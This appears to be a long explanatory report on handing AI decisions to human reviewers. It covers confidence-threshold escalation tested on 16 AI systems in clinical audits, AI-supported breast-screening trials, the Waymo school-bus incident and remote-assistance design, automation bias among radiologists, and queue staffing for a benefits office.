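The researchers tried READY on 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the system determines whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It looks up the scan time, compares blood tests from before and after, checks for long-term dialysis and applies a medical standard. It then answers "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence as a percentage. If that is below the threshold, the case goes to a clinician.

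Half of the cases (the development half) were used to choose each system's threshold, and the other half to test it. The target was 76% accuracy, and the rule had to reach 81% on the development half to leave a margin. On that half, the systems alone were between 65.9% and 75.7% accurate, so none met the target. The target is still modest, because a hospital that met it exactly would get almost one audit in four wrong.

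GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but one needed much more review.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy on the half it was most confident about | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| AURC | 0.222 | 0.203 |
| AUROC | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Review rate under the chosen rule | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Joint reliability in the final test | 82.8% | 85.6% |
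| Lower confidence bound | 79.7% | 82.6% |

On the 375 test cases, clinicians would have had to review 147 of GPT-5.4's answers and 111 of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 needed fewer reviews because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with AUROC (−0.12), which measures this separation, so a buyer can't infer from a high accuracy score that a system will escalate the right cases.

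GLM-5.2 was the only system that failed. It tied for the highest accuracy, and its rule sent just 10.9% of cases to review. Its joint reliability in the final test was 76.2%, slightly above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%, which was below the target. It would have failed even with perfect reviewers, because its rule sent them too few cases. To pass, it would have needed a larger margin on the development half, which would have raised its review rate to 32.0%.

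The margin mattered for the other systems too. The researchers repeated the procedure at 31 targets, which gave 496 combinations of system and target. With the five-point margin, 95% of the rules passed the final test, compared with only 46% without it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed, but only by sending every case to a clinician. It used only five different confidence values, which allowed few possible thresholds, and none short of full review met the target. Coarse confidence scores also make comparisons at a single target misleading. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen had the better AUROC and AURC. Yet Qwen needed clinicians to review 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because the nearest threshold available to Qwen went well past the target. Buyers should compare systems over a range of targets, especially if they haven't settled on one.

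In 21.9% of runs, the system made a disqualifying error in how it investigated the case, sometimes while still giving the right answer. A stricter definition of success, which counts those runs as failures, raised the average review rate over all targets from 53.0% to 69.8%. It also narrowed the gap between the models at the 76% target, to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5.

The researchers also tried sending a clinician every "indeterminate" answer, whatever its confidence, along with "yes" and "no" answers below a confidence threshold. This needed slightly fewer reviews on average (48.9% against 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviews. Indeterminate answers were right only 49.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the others. An office that already has a good confidence score may still gain from a simple rule based on the type of answer, though it would have to check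 that the pattern holds for its own cases.

### The assumption about reviewers

The study's main weakness is that no clinician reviewed the escalated cases. The researchers assumed that clinicians would get 90% of them right, then repeated the calculations with other values. The results at the 76% target depend heavily on the assumed accuracy.

| Assumed reviewer accuracy | Review rate, GPT-5.4 | Review rate, Sonnet 5 | Systems that had to send every case to review |
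|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% | 9 of 16 |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% | 2 of 16 |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% | 1 of 16 |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% | 1 of 16 |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% | None |

The two systems need almost the same amount of review if clinicians are always right, but GPT-5.4 needs far more if clinicians are right only 80% of the time. The study is good evidence that equally accurate systems can differ in how well they choose cases to escalate, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many clinicians to hire.

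Under this assumption, clinicians are also equally accurate whichever cases they receive. In practice, they may do worse on the cases that are hardest for the system, and seeing the system's answer may sway them.

READY makes the assumption easier to check by reporting the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each rule would still pass. That minimum was 67.7% for Sonnet 5's rule and 89.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna's, which would have failed if reviewers had been slightly less accurate than assumed. A hospital could measure its own clinicians' accuracy on a sample of escalated audits and compare it with the minimum. Even if the rule passes, the approval covers only the population, software version and procedure that the hospital tested.

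### Two studies of breast screening

Researchers in Sweden and Germany have studied AI systems that help radiologists read mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, in real screening programmes. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram and recall the woman for more tests if they suspect cancer.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in the Swedish MASAI trial. The software gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of women at each score. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. At scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists looked at the marks after a first reading without them. They were told to recall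 women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

In PRAIM, the German study, two radiologists read every mammogram in both groups. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software that tagged the least suspicious mammograms as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. The software also had a "safety net". If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious mammograms to be clear, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

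*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the MASAI screening results. In each pair of figures in the table below, the first is for women screened with AI and the second is for women screened without it.

| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| How women entered each group | At random | Radiologists chose whether to use the AI |
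| Women | 53,043 and 52,872 | 260,739 and 201,079 |
| Radiologists | 16 | 119 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7, after adjustment |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 20.9 and 19.4 | 37.4 and 38.3, after adjustment |
| Workload | 61,248 and 109,692 readings | Two radiologists per woman in both groups |
| Cancers that appeared after screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 and 1.76 | Not yet reported |

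### Reading the MASAI results

A computer assigned the women at random, so the two groups should have differed only by chance before anyone read the mammograms. The new procedure is probably why radiologists found more cancers in the AI group (338 against 262). They recalled 83 more women in that group, but 76 more of the recalled women had cancer, so the number of false alarms hardly changed (772 against 765). Radiologists also made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. The trial didn't measure reading time, so the saving in time could be smaller if radiologists read more slowly when nobody else will check the mammogram.

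An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women shows why such trials have to be large. It found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 per 1,000 screened without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.052). The difference became significant only in the full trial.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't necessarily mean missing fewer dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to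 1.18).

Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in return for the lower workload. The top of the confidence interval, 1.18, is just under the limit of 1.20, so the procedure passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the result as a 12% reduction. That is the difference in the sample, but the data are also compatible with no reduction or an 18% increase. The trial gives good evidence that halving the readings for most women did not make screening much worse, and weaker evidence that it reduced interval cancers.

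The AI group had 420 cancers in total, including those found after screening, and the comparison group had 355. Two random groups of this size should contain similar numbers of women with cancer. Some of the 65 extra cases may be due to chance, and some may be cancers that the comparison group's next screening will find. Others may be overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused harm.

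Overdiagnosis would also make the procedure look more sensitive than it is. Sensitivity, here the share of known cancers found at screening, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and every harmless cancer found at screening raises it. Still, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding tissue. Later screening rounds should help show how many of the extra cancers needed to be found.

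MASAI measured the software and radiologists as one system, so nobody had to assume a value for h. For the same reason, it can't separate the effects of the risk scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the riskiest 1%. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so coverage, as defined for the benefits office, was zero. The trial can't show what would happen if the software cleared women without a radiologist reading their mammograms.

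It also tested one AI system with one make of X-ray machine. Fifteen of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and only they could read alone. A clinic with less experienced radiologists might get worse results. A software update can also change the routing. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). The update would send more of the detectable cancers to two radiologists, but there is little reason to expect it to catch more of the cancers that screening misses.

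### Reading the PRAIM results

PRAIM was much larger and closer to everyday practice, with 12 sites and X-ray machines from five manufacturers. But the radiologists decided for each woman whether to use the AI program. Some used it to get through the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. The usual program made discussions with colleagues easier and could enlarge all four images at once, which the AI program couldn't do at first. As a result, the AI group contained more low-risk women.

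Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and changed their analysis. They estimated each mammogram's chance of being in the AI group from which radiologists read it and whether the software had tagged it as normal. They gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be in either group. For example, a mammogram with a 90% chance of being in the AI group would get a weight of 0.1 if it was in that group and 0.9 if it wasn't.

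Before the adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. After it, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the recall rate was 2.5% lower instead of 16% higher. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on whether the adjustment captured the reasons for the radiologists' choices.

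The researchers tested the method by applying it to a placebo that should have had no effect. It estimated an effect of 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a large bias is unlikely but a moderate one is still possible. MASAI, which used random assignment, found a similar increase in cancers detected, and this is stronger evidence that at least part of PRAIM's increase is real.

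PRAIM also recorded how radiologists responded to the software, which is useful evidence about reviewers.

| Safety net in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Mammograms suspicious enough to trigger it | 3,959 |
| Alerts shown, because a radiologist had judged the mammogram clear | 2,233 |
| Alerts accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancers found among them | 204 |

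Radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts they saw, so they were not simply following the software. It will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to real cancers and whether AI changed the number of interval cancers.

The radiologists corrected the software too, finding 20 cancers among the women in the AI group whose mammograms it had tagged as normal. They spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. These times can't show how much time AI saved, because the researchers couldn't measure reading times in the comparison group, and mammograms that look normal may be quicker to read anyway.

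Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. Radiologists would have had 56.7% less reading to do. The AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the comparison group's, and its recall rate would have been 15.0% lower. But the calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms just as they did in the study, and it can't count the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. A clinic that wanted to stop reading the tagged mammograms would need a trial of that arrangement that measured interval cancers.

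Much of the increase in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are still inside the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. Radiologists using AI found 1.4 cases per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. For invasive cancers, the rates were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. It is therefore less clear from PRAIM than from MASAI how much women benefited from the extra detections.

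### A trial for the benefits office

The office could run its own version of MASAI. As claims arrive, a computer would assign each one at random either to the software and its reviewers or to a caseworker alone. Experts who didn't know which group a claim belonged to would then establish the right answer, because appeals alone would reveal too few of the errors.

Like the Swedish researchers, the office should decide beforehand how much accuracy it would give up for a lower workload. Suppose it would accept a loss of up to two percentage points. If the true accuracy is 95.6% with the software and 96.4% without it, the office would need about 3,300 claims in each group to have a four in five chance of showing that the loss is within that limit. Caseworkers would have to handle the escalated claims with their usual screens, time limits and queue, or the trial would measure a better review than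 applicants will get.

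## Handing a case over to a person

When the benefits software escalates a claim, the office has to decide what happens to the claim in the meantime, what the caseworker sees and what question they answer. It also needs a plan for answers that are late or look wrong. Poor choices can make a correct escalation useless. In Austin, Texas, a robotaxi stopped where it should have and sent a person a request for help, but the person gave the wrong answer and the robotaxi drove on illegally.

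### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way on the undivided road, in daylight and clear weather. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened next:

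1. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, in the lane beside the Waymo.
5. The agent answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

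There was no crash. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see or how long the answer took. The agency has since added a similar incident from 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

Waymo had already fixed one fault that made its cars drive past school buses. The company explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). After a software release in August 2025, a car that had stopped for a bus might calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street. The updated software no longer put other vehicles' progress ahead of staying still for the bus. Waymo also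 mentions other improvements around school buses, but describes no protection against a wrong answer from a person.

### While the system waits

A system waiting for help needs a minimal risk condition that suits its location. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that a driverless truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The Waymo on East Oltorf Street was already in a suitable state because it had no passengers, the law required it to stay put, and waiting meant only a short delay.

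A stopped car can be dangerous. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. A company that runs driverless cars therefore has to plan who can move a stopped vehicle, and how quickly. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

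Sometimes a person working remotely has to do something the car can't. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived, according to the NTSB. The child reported minor injuries.

In the benefits office, an applicant with rent due on Friday may need an advance payment while the claim is on hold, so the handover should show the caseworker when the rent is due.

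### What the reviewer sees and is asked

The Austin agent needed to see the flashing lights and the stop arms. A still picture may be taken while flashing lights are off, so an agent needs a few seconds of video to judge them. The agent may also have seen four cars drive past the bus, which could have suggested that its signals were off. Both explanations are possible, but the NTSB has endorsed neither.

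The wording of the question also left room for error. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. An operator could ask instead:

- What kind of vehicle is this?
- Are its red lights flashing, or is a stop arm out?
- Can you see it clearly enough to tell?

The screen could also warn that the car will pass the bus if the agent answers "No". An agent who knows this may take a second look. The options should include "can't tell", and the car should stay where it is if the agent chooses that answer.

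For the hospital porter's claim, "Approve this refusal?" is a poor question because a caseworker can answer it without opening a document. To answer "How many days' pay does this payslip cover?", they have to check the detail the software got wrong. They need the original payslip, since the software's summary would repeat its mistake.

### How long an answer may take

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven US operators of driverless vehicles about their remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports the results, including latency, the delay in sending information between a vehicle and a remote agent. The latency figures are one-way and in milliseconds.

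| Operator | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | Not reported |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to agent, 80 back | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But it found no research or federal standard on how much delay is safe for remote assistance, where the person gives advice and the software drives. The same delay matters much less when the person is only looking at something stationary, such as a parked bus.

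Most of the wait is the time the person takes to read and answer the question. In Waymo's letter to Markey, Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, says the average time between request and advice is "a matter of seconds". Waymo judges its agents on correctness and speed. Measuring speed makes sense when a car is blocking traffic, but it could encourage an agent to answer before checking a school bus's stop arms.

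The Austin agent was in Michigan, and the typical delay for Waymo's US agents is 150 milliseconds, so ordinary latency probably doesn't explain the "No", although the NTSB has not ruled out a bad connection. The car was stationary, so waiting another five seconds would have done little harm. The operator can set a separate time limit for each type of question. The benefits office, for example, could allow a week for a routine claim and a day for one with rent due.

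### Who answers, and how often

Waymo was the only one of the seven operators with remote agents abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence, but not a US one. Markey's office regards this as a safety risk because road rules differ between countries. Waymo replies that these agents learn US road rules, retrain every six months and leave the most complex tasks to a team in the US.

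Markey's office asks whether the Austin agent had a US licence. Waymo's question to the agent was about what the agent could see, and answering it required no knowledge of Texas law. A licence is therefore less relevant to this incident than it would be if Waymo had asked whether the car could legally go.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests reveals little about how well its software drives. Its cars request information even when they could continue safely, and they resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. This is a fair objection to judging a company by its requests alone, but it doesn't apply to two more useful figures, the number of answers that a car acted on and the share of those that were wrong. Without them, nobody outside the company can calculate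 how reliable the cars and their agents are together.

Markey urged NHTSA to investigate and announced that he was working on a bill to set standards for agents' location, qualifications and latency, and to require reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### When no answer comes

Requests can go unanswered because a connection fails or because too many arrive at once, as happened to Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco. Waymo, Motional, Nuro and Zoox all told Markey that their vehicles would move to a safe state if they lost contact. Markey's office points out that this assumes the vehicle can reach that state without help. A car that can't detect whether a lane is closed may also have trouble identifying where it can pull over.

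The default when nobody answers should depend on which mistake does more harm. A car waiting for a stopped school bus should stay where it is, at least until the arms fold away or somebody can look again. A car on a railway crossing should drive off it. In the benefits office, an unanswered escalation should never become an automatic refusal. When the time limit passes, the claim should stay open and go to another caseworker.

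### Whether the system may reject the answer

Waymo's human agents give information or suggest a path, and its software decides whether to use the suggestion. In one example from the company, an agent suggested a route and the car waited to take it because a cyclist was about to enter its path. This arrangement makes sense because an agent's view of the road is always slightly out of date.

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office replied that the Austin incident casts doubt on this, since the car acted on the agent's wrong answer. The incident shows that the protection can fail, but software can reject some kinds of advice more easily than others. For example, it can reject a suggested path if the car detects a cyclist there, but it may request help with whether a bus's signals are active because its sensor data is unclear, which would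 make a wrong answer harder to reject.

The software could still treat the answer as evidence instead of accepting it as fact. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that the signals are active, and agents get such questions wrong 2% of the time. After one "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.70 × 0.02) / (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.98) = 4.5%

That is about one in 22, which is far too high a risk when children may be crossing. The car should stay stopped and send the question to a second agent. If that agent also answers "No" without knowing the first answer, and the two agents' mistakes are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The NTSB has not reported the Waymo's own estimate or whether its software made any such comparison.

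The benefits office should let its software flag a caseworker's answer for rechecking but not overrule it. If a caseworker enters a monthly income of 500 and the tax record shows 2,000, the software can prompt them to check the payslip again. The caseworker's second answer should then stand, because another prompt would only send them back to the same file, and they have the authority to decide.

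### Who can stop the whole service

One wrong answer affects one car, but if a fault keeps recurring, someone may have to suspend the service. Austin's school district counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils travelled to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request. The district could record violations and complain, but the company decided whether to keep driving.

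In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, safety engineer Koopman argues that Waymo should have excluded stopped school buses from its operational design domain until it fixed the fault. Koopman suggests avoiding bus routes at the relevant times or putting safety drivers in the cars. Timetables for school stops are public, and the Austin district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016.

Waymo told an Austin television station that its cars had 12 times fewer pedestrian-injury crashes than human drivers, and that its performance around buses had improved. If the crash figure is right, replacing Waymo trips with ordinary car trips could put other pedestrians at risk. But the district wanted a pause only during certain hours, and a good average doesn't justify accepting a known fault around children.

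Koopman also puts Waymo's violation rate in Austin at 12% (24 violations with about 200 cars), against roughly 1% for human drivers. This comparison probably overstates the gap, because a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. A fairer measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Human drivers were also part of the problem on 12 January, when they drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus.

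NHTSA has since questioned whether Waymo's fix worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November the agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the company completed the update. The inquiry will also examine what caused those later incidents. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it, often with a camera on the bus.

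Before launch, a benefits office can write down what would trigger a suspension of automatic decisions and name a manager who can order one. For example, the software could stop deciding claims with a particular payslip layout after that layout causes three wrongful refusals within a week. Caseworkers and local advice charities should be able to report such patterns directly to the manager.

### When reviewers follow a wrong suggestion

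Many handovers suggest an answer to the person receiving the case, although the question in Austin didn't, at least as the NTSB describes it. For example, a caseworker may open a claim and see "refuse, 98%" above the documents, which makes automation bias more likely.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram is. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

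| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The same radiologists saw both right and wrong suggestions, so differences between people can't explain the drop. The size of the drop in a hospital is less clear, because the experiment put no patients at risk and the purported system was wrong on 30% of the later cases. A real system that is wrong less often would mislead people less often, but people might also trust it more.

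*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and normal features can look like one. Each reader assessed every scan twice, once with the AI system's marks and once without. On scans where the system had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and seven of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

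The two experiments gave different results on whether long experience protects people. The aneurysm study had so few readers that one unusually sceptical person could have changed a group's result. The tasks also differed, and Dratsch and colleagues had deliberately built up trust first. An office shouldn't assume that its senior caseworkers are protected.

Warnings may not help much either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites evidence that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. It also describes an AI assistant for pathologists that improved their results overall but led them to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases. Escalated cases are often the hard ones, so an assistant that helps on average may do harm in the review queue. Language models could make this worse, because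 a fluent explanation can sound more certain than the answer deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a plausible concern that researchers have not yet tested directly.

People can also trust AI systems too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject information because it comes from a machine. If a redesigned screen made caseworkers ignore every suggestion, they would miss the correct ones too.

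### Three remedies and their cost

Reviewers can record their own decision before they see the machine's. The German breast-screening study used a version of this, in which the software showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged a suspicious mammogram clear. Radiologists rejected many of those alerts, and the ones they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. In the Swedish trial, radiologists first read the mammograms without the software's marks, although they could already see its risk score. Both results are consistent with people keeping their own judgement. Neither study compared this order with showing the software's output first, so they can't show how much the order helped.

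The system could also show the evidence without a verdict. The benefits screen could put the payslip beside the tax record and highlight the two income figures, without displaying "refuse". This avoids the kind of suggestion that misled the radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment. But highlighting can mislead too. The aneurysm software swayed inexperienced readers by marking places on a scan. If the benefits software has misread the porter's pay period, it may highlight the wrong line. Caseworkers should therefore see the whole document, and the office should test whether highlights help them find errors or stop them from looking elsewhere.

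A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes, but a wrong suggestion from the machine can push both towards the same mistake. In the BI-RADS experiment, moderately experienced radiologists misread 75.2% of mammograms when given a wrong suggestion. At that rate, two such radiologists would both be wrong on 57% of these mammograms, even if their mistakes were otherwise independent. The second reviewer should therefore see neither the first reviewer's answer nor the machine's.

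The Swedish trial also gives a reason not to add a second person everywhere. Its comparison group, where two radiologists read every mammogram, needed far more readings than the AI group but found fewer cancers at screening. Organisations can save second reviews for answers that permit something dangerous or hard to undo. In Austin, a second agent would have checked only "No" answers, which would have added a few seconds' wait beside the bus.

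The table shows how each remedy might affect the benefits office, where three caseworkers have a combined 24 working hours a day. The times are assumptions, and the office would need to measure its own.

| Method | Time per claim | Claims a day |
|---|---|---|
| Check the software's proposed decision | 4 minutes | 360 |
| See the evidence without a verdict | 10 minutes | 144 |
| Decide first, then compare with the software | 13 minutes | 110 |
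| Two caseworkers decide independently | 24 minutes | 60 |

To choose between them, the office can plant claims with proposals known to be wrong in a test batch and assign each claim at random to one of the methods. It could score the test the way *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) scored a simulation in which trainee radiologists received some deliberately wrong advice. That study counted an answer as automation bias only if it matched the wrong suggestion, and it scored the diagnosis separately from the decision about what to do next. The office could likewise record whether a caseworker misread the payslip, wrongly refused the claim, or both.

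To test whether a second reviewer still helps once both reviewers can see the software's output, the office could borrow a design from *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). In that study, radiologists did double readings and discussed the results, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. The break makes people less likely to remember their earlier answers.

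Suppose the proposed decision is wrong in 20 of a day's 120 escalated claims. Caseworkers who check the proposal catch eight of these errors, and caseworkers who decide before seeing it catch 16. Deciding first takes 26 hours instead of eight, or 2.25 extra hours for each additional error caught. At the office's rate of 20 for a 12-minute review, that is 225 per error, well below the 400 that a wrong decision costs on average. The slower method is worth paying for, but it needs two more hours a day than the three caseworkers have.

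## Staffing the review queue and monitoring it after launch

A well-designed handover still fails if nobody is free to take the case. With the 15% cut-off, the benefits office's software escalates 25 claims an hour, or 200 in an eight-hour day, and a caseworker can review five an hour. Five caseworkers could keep up if claims arrived steadily and every review took 12 minutes, but claims arrive unevenly and some reviews take longer, so the office needs spare capacity. After launch, the office also has to check that the software still escalates the right claims and that caseworkers still decide them well.

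### The arithmetic of a queue

Call centres estimate how many staff they need with a formula called Erlang C. It gives the probability that a new case arrives when every reviewer is busy:

P(wait) = B / [B + sum over k from 0 to N − 1 of Aᵏ/k!]

where B = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

mean wait = P(wait) / (Nμ − λ)

N is the number of reviewers, λ is the number of cases arriving per hour, and μ is the number one reviewer can handle per hour. A is λ/μ, the number of reviewers the work would keep fully busy. For the office, A is 25/5 = 5. With six reviewers, B is 130.2 and the sum is 91.4:

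P(wait) = 130.2 / (130.2 + 91.4) = 0.59

mean wait = 0.59 / (30 − 25) = 0.12 hours, or 7 minutes

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Cases that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | Nearly all, eventually | Keeps growing |
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 7 minutes |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 40 seconds |

Five reviewers have no spare time to catch up after a busy hour, so the backlog tends to grow. Adding a sixth and a seventh shortens waits a lot, but an eighth helps much less. Some cases also wait much longer than the mean. With six reviewers, about one case in 20 waits more than half an hour.

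The number of reviewers an organisation needs should depend on how long a case can safely wait. A seven-minute wait matters a great deal for a robotaxi standing in a junction, but hardly at all for a benefits claim that the office has ten working days to decide.

### Why unusual cases arrive together

Suppose the government changes the benefits form and the software can't read one of the new fields. Escalations double to 50 an hour, but six caseworkers can review only 30. The backlog grows by 20 claims an hour, so after three hours it reaches 60 and a new claim waits two hours for review.

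If the supplier then fixes the software, escalations return to 25 an hour. The caseworkers can handle 30, so they clear the backlog at five claims an hour, which takes 12 hours, or a day and a half of office time. If the rest of the week is normal, the weekly average is about 27 escalations an hour, which is still below capacity, so a manager who looked only at that average would see no problem.

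Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently. If they did, the office would see 50 or more escalations in an hour about once in 70 years. But unusual cases often share a cause. A changed form affects everyone who fills it in, and a factory closure sends the office hundreds of similar claims at once. The formula is useful for an ordinary day, but the office needs a separate plan for surges.

The timing of requests for human help matters even when they add up to little work. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) compares rules for dispatching delivery robots that sometimes need help from hospital porters. Counting the minutes of work that robots save overstates the relief to staff, because calls for help can come when porters have other duties. One additional check cut the share of missions that started when no porter was available from 46% to 21%. It also reduced the time saved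 from 11.9 to 6.5 minutes a day, so a hospital that looked only at minutes saved would have rejected the check.

Surges in requests for help can be far larger for a national fleet. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate of the staff needed if software did all the driving in the United States. If each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts would be enough. An emergency that stopped vehicles over a large area could produce 147,000 simultaneous requests, more than seven for each operator even if all of them were on duty.

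### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it can go, then waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission this account of the day:

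1. From about noon, some lights failed, but the cars crossed those junctions without notable problems.
2. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power.
3. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions.
4. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and started parking cars or calling them back to depots.
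5. The next day, it resumed service except where the power was still out.

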